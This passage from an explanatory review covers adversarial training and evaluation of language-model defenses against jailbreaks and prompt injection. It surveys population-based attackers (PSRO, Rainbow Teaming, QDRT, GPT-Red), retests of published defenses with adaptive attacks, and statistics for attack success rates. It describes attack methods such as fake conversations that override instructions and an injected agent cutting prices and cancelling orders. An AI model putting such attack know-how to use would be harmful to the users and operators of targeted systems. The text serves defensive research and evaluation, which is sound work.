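A score against a training partner can therefore be as misleading as a matched attack success rate. In two other games, where the players hardly needed to react to each other, neither method lost much.

These results are for the whole mixture of policies, but a developer usually deploys one model. Using only the last policy raised the loss to 14.7% on the smallest map and 27% on the middle one, though it lowered the loss to 11.8% on the largest. Keeping only the newest policy can therefore lose part of the benefit.

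PSRO also requires a lot of compute. Each new policy is trained separately and may have to relearn the basics, and the payoff table needs an entry for every attacker-defender pair. Going from ten attackers and ten defenders to eleven of each adds 21 matchups. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing these matchups as the method's main use of compute.

According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), the theoretical guarantees don't extend beyond two-player games with exactly opposed interests. A defender that also loses reward for refusing harmless requests is not playing such a game. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that the new policies needn't be best responses, but each side must keep adding novel ones.

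That last condition is a problem for an attacker prone to mode collapse. Suppose the learner never finds family C because its starting model almost never writes such attacks. After round 3, the method would add D, then a defender that blocks D, and would stop at a success rate of 28.6%. It would reach this shallow equilibrium only because the learner missed C, which would still succeed 40% of the time against the final mixture of defenders.

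### Several adversaries for one robot

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested a much simpler population on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each adversary adds small forces to the robot's movements and earns whatever reward the robot loses.

A robot walking east in a crosswind illustrates the weakness of training against a single adversary. If the adversary always blows wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, if the robot leans against one, another can exploit that by pushing from the opposite side.

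Their method picks one adversary uniformly at random from the population at the start of each practice run. Nothing rewards the adversaries for differing. The researchers rely on different random starting parameters and the noise in training to separate them.

The robots then faced eight new conditions in which some body parts had more friction than usual and others less. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs. The last column is for robots that trained with randomly varied mass and friction instead of an adversary.

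| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries helped a lot on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah. On Ant, training against three adversaries was only 2% better than training against one, and training against five was no better than against one.

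In another test, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained with three did well against all of them. The researchers acknowledge that weakness in the three adversaries could also explain this result, but the better results under new physical conditions count against that explanation, at least for Hopper and Half-Cheetah.

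On the Hopper task, robustness peaked with three adversaries and roughly declined from there up to eleven, the largest number tested. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it. The researchers suspect that this made the adversaries weaker, but they did not test it.

Populations that rely on chance for variety can also fill up with duplicates. Suppose four of the five attackers in the earlier example settle on A and the fifth on B. A defender that meets all five equally often does best by blocking A, which lowers its average failure rate to 10%, but B still succeeds in half of its attempts. Equilibrium weights avoid this mistake because copies of A would share the weight of a single strategy. But the weights can't supply a missing attack family, so the training spent on the copies is still wasted.

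Training with random physics gave the worst results on Half-Cheetah, even in tests with the same mass and friction settings used in training. The robot had learned to do well at low friction and badly at other friction levels. Sampling equally from a population of attackers also optimizes average performance, so it can likewise produce a defender that does well against some attackers and badly against others.

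### Archives of prompts

A population can also consist of prompts. Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods, looks for a good solution in every cell of a grid instead of a single best solution overall. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to jailbreaks, using a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles with one prompt in each cell.

At every step, the program takes a random prompt from the grid and picks a different cell for the new prompt, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's risk category and then its style. If the result isn't too similar to the original, the target model answers it, and another model judges whether that answer is more harmful than the answer to the prompt already in the cell. If so, the new prompt replaces the old one.

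This differs from a diversity reward because prompts compete only within their own cell, so a very effective role-play prompt can't replace a mediocre misspelling prompt. The search can still adapt the role-play prompt into a better misspelling prompt, and versions of the search that couldn't build on prompts from other cells did worse.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. But a full grid may not contain 100 different attacks. Without the similarity check, the success rate against Llama 2 rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures overlap among the prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. The program also files each prompt under the style it requested, without using a classifier to check that the prompt has that style.

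Samvelyan and colleagues then used the archives to train a defender, and the result illustrates false confidence. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the newly trained model, the attack success rate reached 39%.

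The first figure understated the defender's failure rate by at least 38 percentage points, even though its 300 prompts were new to the defender and covered every cell. Those prompts came from the same search against the old model as the training prompts, so they probably exploited many of the weaknesses that training had just fixed. The new search used the same 100 cells, so its successful prompts fell in categories the defender had trained on. Training still reduced the failure rate from 92% to 39%, and the researchers expect further rounds to reduce it more.

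*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes the original method, Rainbow Teaming, for keeping only one prompt per cell. Storing more prompts would help add variety within each cell, but it would not help find attack strategies that fall outside the existing cells. Samvelyan and colleagues list Rainbow Teaming's fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that future versions discover categories themselves.

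### Giving each attacker its own styles

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines trained attackers with a grid of 11 attack styles and 14 risk categories. Its method, QDRT, divides the styles among four attackers, each of which covers its styles in every risk category. An attack's reward is the product of three probabilities: that the reply is unsafe, that it falls in the requested risk category and that the prompt has the requested style. Every 400 training steps, QDRT reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most. Because no two attackers are assigned the same style, training gives them little incentive to duplicate each other.

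The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled against three target models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| One attacker, ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One attacker, GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Attacker that imitated examples for a named cell | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

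The fourth row suggests that much of the coverage comes from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. That attacker was trained without reinforcement learning, yet it covered at least as much of the grid as the GFlowNet attacker. The number of attackers also seems to matter, since in smaller tests several attackers without assigned cells did better than one trained with the same loss. But with the full method on Gemma 2, two attackers already covered 96% of the grid, and eight attackers covered no more of it than four did.

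A cell counts as filled even if its prompt works poorly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average harmfulness score per filled cell was about 0.69 out of 1 for QDRT and 0.70 for the GFlowNet attacker, so QDRT's advantage came from filling more cells rather than from stronger attacks.

When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, QDRT still led on a score that combines harmfulness and coverage. They acknowledge that another list of styles could change the scores. For example, one of their 11 styles is an undisguised request, while all fictional framings would have to share one or two cells. They also didn't train a defender on the attacks, so their results concern only what the attackers can write.

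### A game between two populations

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied policy-space response oracles (PSRO) to red teaming, with populations of both attackers and defenders. They illustrate mode collapse with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Requests about stealing made up 54.7% of the attacker's output, and requests about killing made up another 23.1%.

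In the game, an attacker and a defender converse over several turns, and a trained model scores how harmful the defender's replies are. Each iteration trains a new attacker against the current mixture of defenders and a new defender against the current mixture of attackers. Each is then added to its respective pool, and the program solves for new mixtures. The training objective also rewards a new attacker or defender for increasing the distances between members of its pool, measured on summaries of what each member writes.

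Ma and colleagues report that training both sides produces stronger attackers and safer defenders than training only one. They also prove that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the proof requires the weight on the diversity term to shrink toward zero, so it doesn't cover a diversity reward that stays on throughout training. Because the payoff depends only on how harmful the replies are, a defender that refused everything would do well in the game, as with Self-RedTeam's theorem.

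Their models had three billion parameters and only generated text. Researchers have since applied adversarial training to agents that use tools. Examples include Google's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (ARLAS, 2025) and *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents against adaptive prompt injection in a simulated web.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

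The largest published experiment of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red, with one attacker and many defenders, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. In each round, the program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and the place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker tests drafts on that defender, then submits one and earns a reward if that draft achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing its original task.

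In preliminary experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, though they don't report how many such runs they made or what share of them collapsed. They found that adding defenders prevented the collapse, especially defenders that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack beats them all, so the attacker does better by probing each one for its weakness.

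In one demonstration, researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for one defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which the researchers took as evidence that the attacker had tailored its strategies to each opponent.

That is a reasonable reading, but the test has two weaknesses. A model's replies vary, so some attacks that succeed once will fail on a second try against the same defender. This could explain part of the drop, and replaying each attack against its original defender would show how much. The attacker could also have learned one trick for each of the nine defenders, which would leave it as narrow as before against any one of them. Wallace and colleagues say that the finished GPT-Red writes varied attacks even within a single task, but they base this on reading samples and give no measurement.

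Training the defenders also mattered. When only the attacker trained, it learned mainly to beat the defender it practiced on, did worse against others and was more likely to collapse. In a run where both sides trained, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. This fits the results from Self-RedTeam and TriPlay-RL better than it fits those from the follow-up to Tava's experiment, whose defender was weak.

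For the final run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a set of its past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The resulting attacker could successfully attack systems it had never trained on. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it succeeded more often than the human contestants had. After practicing in a simulation, it also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item for resale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

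These results show that the full training method produces a strong attacker, but not how much using many defenders contributed, because Wallace and colleagues don't report the same tests for an attacker trained against only one defender. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

The paper's appendix also hints that attackers specialize easily. Some of OpenAI's tests use attacks from three earlier runs. One run had specialized in imitating the defender's reasoning, another in fake conversations that override the defender's instructions, and the third in short messages with unusual formatting. Wallace and colleagues don't say how many defenders these attackers faced. But if separate runs tend to settle on different styles, a developer could get some variety with little extra effort by keeping the attackers from several runs.

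### Many defenders or many attackers

One attacker facing many defenders has a different incentive if it can tell them apart. In the opening example, an attacker that couldn't tell the two defenders apart had to find C. An attacker that can test drafts first, as GPT-Red does, would use B against the defender that blocks A, and A against the one that blocks B. It would score 55% instead of 40% and would never need C. But if a third defender blocked both A and B, C would be the best attack against it. This may be why defenders with different strengths helped OpenAI's attacker most.

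Weak defenders add little to a training population because attackers can learn easy tricks from them that don't work against strong defenders. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, 64% of the prompts found against Llama 2-chat 7B also worked on the less robust Mistral 7B, but only 1% of those found against Mistral worked on Llama 2.

Training one defender against many attackers addresses the opposite problem, a defender that learns to stop only one opponent. But the attackers all gain from the same weakness, so they may all choose the same attack and, once the defender blocks it, all switch to the same next one. Random starting points kept the robots' adversaries different enough to help on two of the three robots. Language-model attackers usually start from the same pretrained model, so they are more likely to duplicate each other, and a developer may have to assign them different styles or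 reward them for differing.

With many defenders, all the attacker's practice improves a single policy, but the developer has to run several large models as opponents. With many attackers, each gets only a share of the practice. PSRO uses populations on both sides, so it has both drawbacks, and it also requires computing the payoff table.

None of these experiments compares one attacker with several at equal compute. The GPT-Red work trained a language model against one attacker that had learned from many defenders, and the QDRT work trained several attackers but no defender. The clearest comparison of how robust defenders are after training against one attacker or several still comes from simulated robots.

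## Testing a defense with attackers it was not trained against

A low attack success rate at the end of training can come from a strong defender or from an attacker that has become too weak to beat most defenders. An evaluator can tell which by testing each separately against opponents it did not face in training.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix records how often each attacker succeeds against each defender. The table gives the matrices for three invented training runs, each with a matched ASR of 3%. The outside models in each matrix were not used in that training run.

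| Run | Attacker | Early defender | Final defender | Outside defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 40% | 2% | 35% |
| | Final | 70% | 3% | 60% |
| | Outside | 55% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | Early | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| | Final | 12% | 3% | 10% |
| | Outside | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | Early | 40% | 4% | 35% |
| | Final | 70% | 3% | 60% |
| | Outside | 55% | 40% | 50% |

In run 2, the final attacker does badly against every defender, and an earlier version of it beats the final defender more often, so the attacker has weakened, as MAGIC's did. In run 1, the final attacker beats the outside defender 60% of the time, so its failure against the final defender is some evidence of that defender's strength.

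Run 3 has the same row for the final attacker as run 1, but the outside attacker succeeds 40% of the time against the final defender. The defender has learned to stop its training partner and little else. Testing the attacker on unseen defenders can therefore reveal that the attacker has become weak, but it can't show that the defender is robust. To assess the defender, the evaluator needs the final defender's column. The highest entry in that column is a lower bound on the defender's failure rate under the best available attack, and it is 5%, 45% and 40% in runs 1, 2 and 3.

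The outside attacker also needs its own row, because if it failed against all three defenders, its failure against the final one would not be evidence that the final defense is strong. It should differ from the training attacker in more than its random seed, so that the two don't miss the same attacks. It should also be able to train or search against the final defender, because otherwise it may fail only because it hasn't adapted to that defender.

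### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations, which typically used fixed attacks or weak searches, had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

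Seven of the defenses can be added to an existing model. The researchers tested these on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard injection. The adaptive attack is an evolutionary search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
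|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, but the adaptive search beat the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. A developer who added any of these defenses and measured a 0% success rate for the fixed attack might have wrongly credited the defense.

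The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel, redirecting the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

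Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on prompting add no robustness. The table mostly supports this, but Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so it is unclear whether this drop is real. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

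Knowing the defense also helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew fully how it works.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because it compares a crowd with a single run of one program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the humans' advantage may therefore have come from having many attackers with different ideas.

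### GPT-5.6 and its training attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more thoroughly than most of those defenses were tested. It trained the model on prompt injections written by GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues sorted these attacks by how often they worked against a defender, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out all agentic coding tasks for testing, along with one dataset from each domain, such as web search.

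| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test | That it learned only the training attacks or tasks |
| GPT-Red writes new attacks in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | That it resists only recorded attacks |
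| Human attacks from the same competition, replayed | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error | That those particular attacks still work |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, GPT-5.1 only 5.2% | That it is still as vulnerable to this family |

Splitting the attacks by strength is a harder test than splitting them at random, because the defender has to handle stronger attacks than it trained on. But both halves come from GPT-Red, so any attack family that GPT-Red never uses is missing from both. The same limitation applies to five of the six direct-injection benchmarks, which contain attacks from OpenAI's own attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, comes from outside OpenAI.

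In the second test, GPT-Red can adapt its attacks to the model, unlike recorded attacks. GPT-Red was also still a strong attacker. On the same competition's scenarios, it found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Its low success rate against GPT-5.6 therefore reflects a better defender, as in runs 1 and 3 of the invented example. However, OpenAI's tests can't fully distinguish between those two cases. GPT-Red's parameters stayed fixed both while GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks and during the test, so the defender was trained last.

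An attack success rate also depends on what is counted. An August addition to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. By that measure, GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Its indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If queries succeeded independently at Sol's indirect rate, 20 queries would produce at least one success 54% of the time. But the successes may cluster in a few scenarios, which only a per-scenario rate would show.

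### Outside attackers since July

Yin, Jin and colleagues attacked Luna and Terra with a small language model trained by reinforcement learning in *Climbing the Hill* (2026). They used AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection tests in shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. The attacker trained only on the GitHub tests and had access to the defender's replies but not its internals. The table compares success rates per attempt, with OpenAI's own figures in the first row.

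| Attacker | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, on OpenAI's scenarios | 2.94% | 3.32% |
| Trained directly on the target, two existing methods | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on GPT-5-nano, then the target | 66.3% | 0.9% |
| Trained on GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% | 18.3% |

With ten attempts per test, the last attacker succeeded at least once in 93.8% of the tests on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

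The zeros in the second row reflect the attackers' training rather than the defenders' strength. All of the attackers' early attempts failed, so they had nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues solved this by training against weaker models first, but starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano produced an attacker that succeeded against Luna only 0.4% of the time. An evaluator who had tried only the two existing methods, or only the sequence starting with GPT-4o-mini, could have reported that Luna was almost invulnerable.

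The comparison with GPT-Red is loose because the scenarios differ and because Yin and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used roughly the equivalent of high. These differences may explain part of the gap between 3% and 70% on Luna. The models' safety ranking also reversed, since Luna had the lower rate under GPT-Red but by far the higher rate under the outside attacker.

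In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks, attacks succeeded against the flagship, Sol, in 33.3% of cases (±6.7 points) and against the newer GPT-6 Astra in 7.6%. PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result suggests that a rate under 4% does not describe Sol's robustness in general. The security vendor Penligent says that, according to the system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing before launch.

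OpenAI's perfect score on replayed human attacks should also be interpreted cautiously. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks, first with stored injections and then with up to 64 attempts that could adapt to the agent. The attack success rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23% on GPT-5.5 and from 2.05% to 30.66% on Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 looked like the safest of the seven against stored attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it about twice as often as against Sonnet 5.

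Human attackers may not be a sufficient check either. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models fail on less than 1% of attacks transferred from a public human competition. The paper's own attacker is a group of language-model agents that work in teams, share notes and see each other's best attempts. It could still reliably make models that had seemed robust follow injected instructions, and every model tested became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. The attacker's goals were harmless, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task, because a model that refuses a harmful injected instruction may have recognized the harm without having learned to ignore injections. The results therefore don't measure how often an attacker could cause damage.

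### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Human attackers can repeat themselves too. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a story generator that never described a character being injured. A classifier rejected any proposed sentence it judged too likely to contain an injury. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, first by hand and later with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers trained the classifier on what the contractors found and on GPT-3's paraphrases of the handwritten examples.

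The researchers measured robustness by how long contractors took to find another injury the classifier missed. After adversarial training, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Time is a useful measure because it can show improvement even when attackers almost always succeed eventually. On ordinary story continuations, though, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after training.

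Four months later, Ziegler, writing as dmz in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), said that the original blog post had been too positive. A colleague had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%. Many contractors had found simple tactics and kept using them. They had little reason to try anything else because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks.

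Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of its contractors' attacks. The longer search times can't confirm or rule this out, because the contractors who tested the final classifier used the same tool that had produced the training examples. The classifier was also too small to learn its training attacks well, so the project provides little evidence about what adversarial training could do with a better model.

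### What no successes in 300 tries means

Suppose an attacker makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%.$$

If all $n$ attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. For Ziegler and colleagues' 2 misses in 2,447, the bound is about 0.26%.

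Independence is a strong assumption for a collapsed attacker. If the 300 attempts are 30 attacks repeated ten times each, and a repeated attack always gets the same result, then the effective $n$ is 30 and the bound is 9.5%. If the repeats are near-copies, the effective $n$ is between 30 and 300.

The bound also applies only to this attacker's mix of attacks, so the success rate could be higher for families it seldom uses. And a rate below 1% may not be low enough. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 0.2% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching at medium reasoning effort. At that rate, there is a 55% chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail, even though persistent participants in the competition did break the defense.

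### Estimating the families nobody has seen

An evaluator can also ask how much the attacker has left to find. Let $n_1$ be the number of exploit families that appear exactly once among $n$ successful attacks. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next success belongs to a new family is

$$\hat u=\frac{n_1}{n}.$$

If family $b$ has probability $p_b$, the probability that it is missing from $n$ attacks and appears in the next one is $p_b(1-p_b)^n$. Summing over families gives the total probability that the next attack comes from a new family, $\sum_b p_b(1-p_b)^n$. The expected number of families seen exactly once in $n$ attacks is $\sum_b n\,p_b(1-p_b)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_b p_b(1-p_b)^{n-1}$, which is almost the same as the total probability of a new family.

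Suppose two attackers each have 200 successes. The first used 45 families, 24 of them only once, so the estimated chance that its next success comes from a new family is 24/200, or 12%. The second used three families, 130, 50 and 20 times, so its estimate is zero because no family appears only once. The estimate makes the collapsed attacker's search look complete, even though it found far fewer families.

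Both estimates may be accurate as predictions of what the same attacker will write next, but they do not estimate how many families would work if somebody tried them. A second attacker gives a better check. If 35 of its 50 successes against the same defender are in families that the first attacker never used, then the first attacker missed the families behind 70% of those successes, whatever its Good–Turing estimate.

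### Judge errors and attack budgets

If the true success rate is $r$, and the judge catches a share $c$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the expected measured rate is

$$cr+f(1-r).$$

With $c=90\%$ and $f=1\%$, a true rate of 5% is measured as 5.45%, but a true rate of 0.05% is measured as 1.04%, almost all of it from false alarms. Repeated attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. If all 50 attacks in a series fail, this judge still reports at least one success 39% of the time. OpenAI warns of the same problem in its jailbreak tests, where a high attack budget requires the grader to be as robust as the model.

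The choice of judge can also matter at ordinary attack success rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average, compared with 15.4% for a rule-based check.

Judge errors are more likely when the attacker trains on the judge's scores. Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which raised its score without exposing a weakness in the defense. The researchers checked by hand every attack scored as successful. This removes false alarms but doesn't find successful attacks that the judge missed, so an evaluator should also read a random sample of the attacks scored as failures. When the attacker's goal is a specific action, a program can check whether the agent took it, as in Kurakin, Karande and colleagues' scoring.

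The number of queries is only a rough measure of an attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could learn from each reply succeeded more often than one making the same number of independent attempts. *Divide and Inject* (2026) gave two search methods equal numbers of candidate attacks, but one processed much longer texts and so used more computation per candidate. On GPT-4.1, that method was behind early in the search and caught up later, so a test with a smaller budget would have ranked the two differently. Training is also part of the budget. Yin and colleagues' attacker made ten attempts per test, but it had first been trained against as many as three models.

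Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they think several independent searches would do better than one longer search.

### What a robustness report should disclose

A reader can judge a low attack success rate only if the report gives:

- the threat model, what the attacker knew about the defense, and which protections outside the model were switched on;
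- each attacker's starting model and training, and whether its attacks, or those of a related attacker, went into the defender's training;
- each attacker's success rate against other defenders, including an undefended version of the model;
- the defender's result against every attacker, with the worst one stated separately from the average;
- whether each attacker could revise its attacks, or train further, against the final defender;
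- success rates per attempt and per goal, the number of distinct attacks, and an upper bound where nothing succeeded;
- the list of exploit families and how many successes fell into each;
- success as a function of budget, with queries, tokens and training compute;
- the judge's error rates on hand-checked successes and failures;
- how often the defender still completes ordinary tasks and answers harmless requests that resemble attacks.
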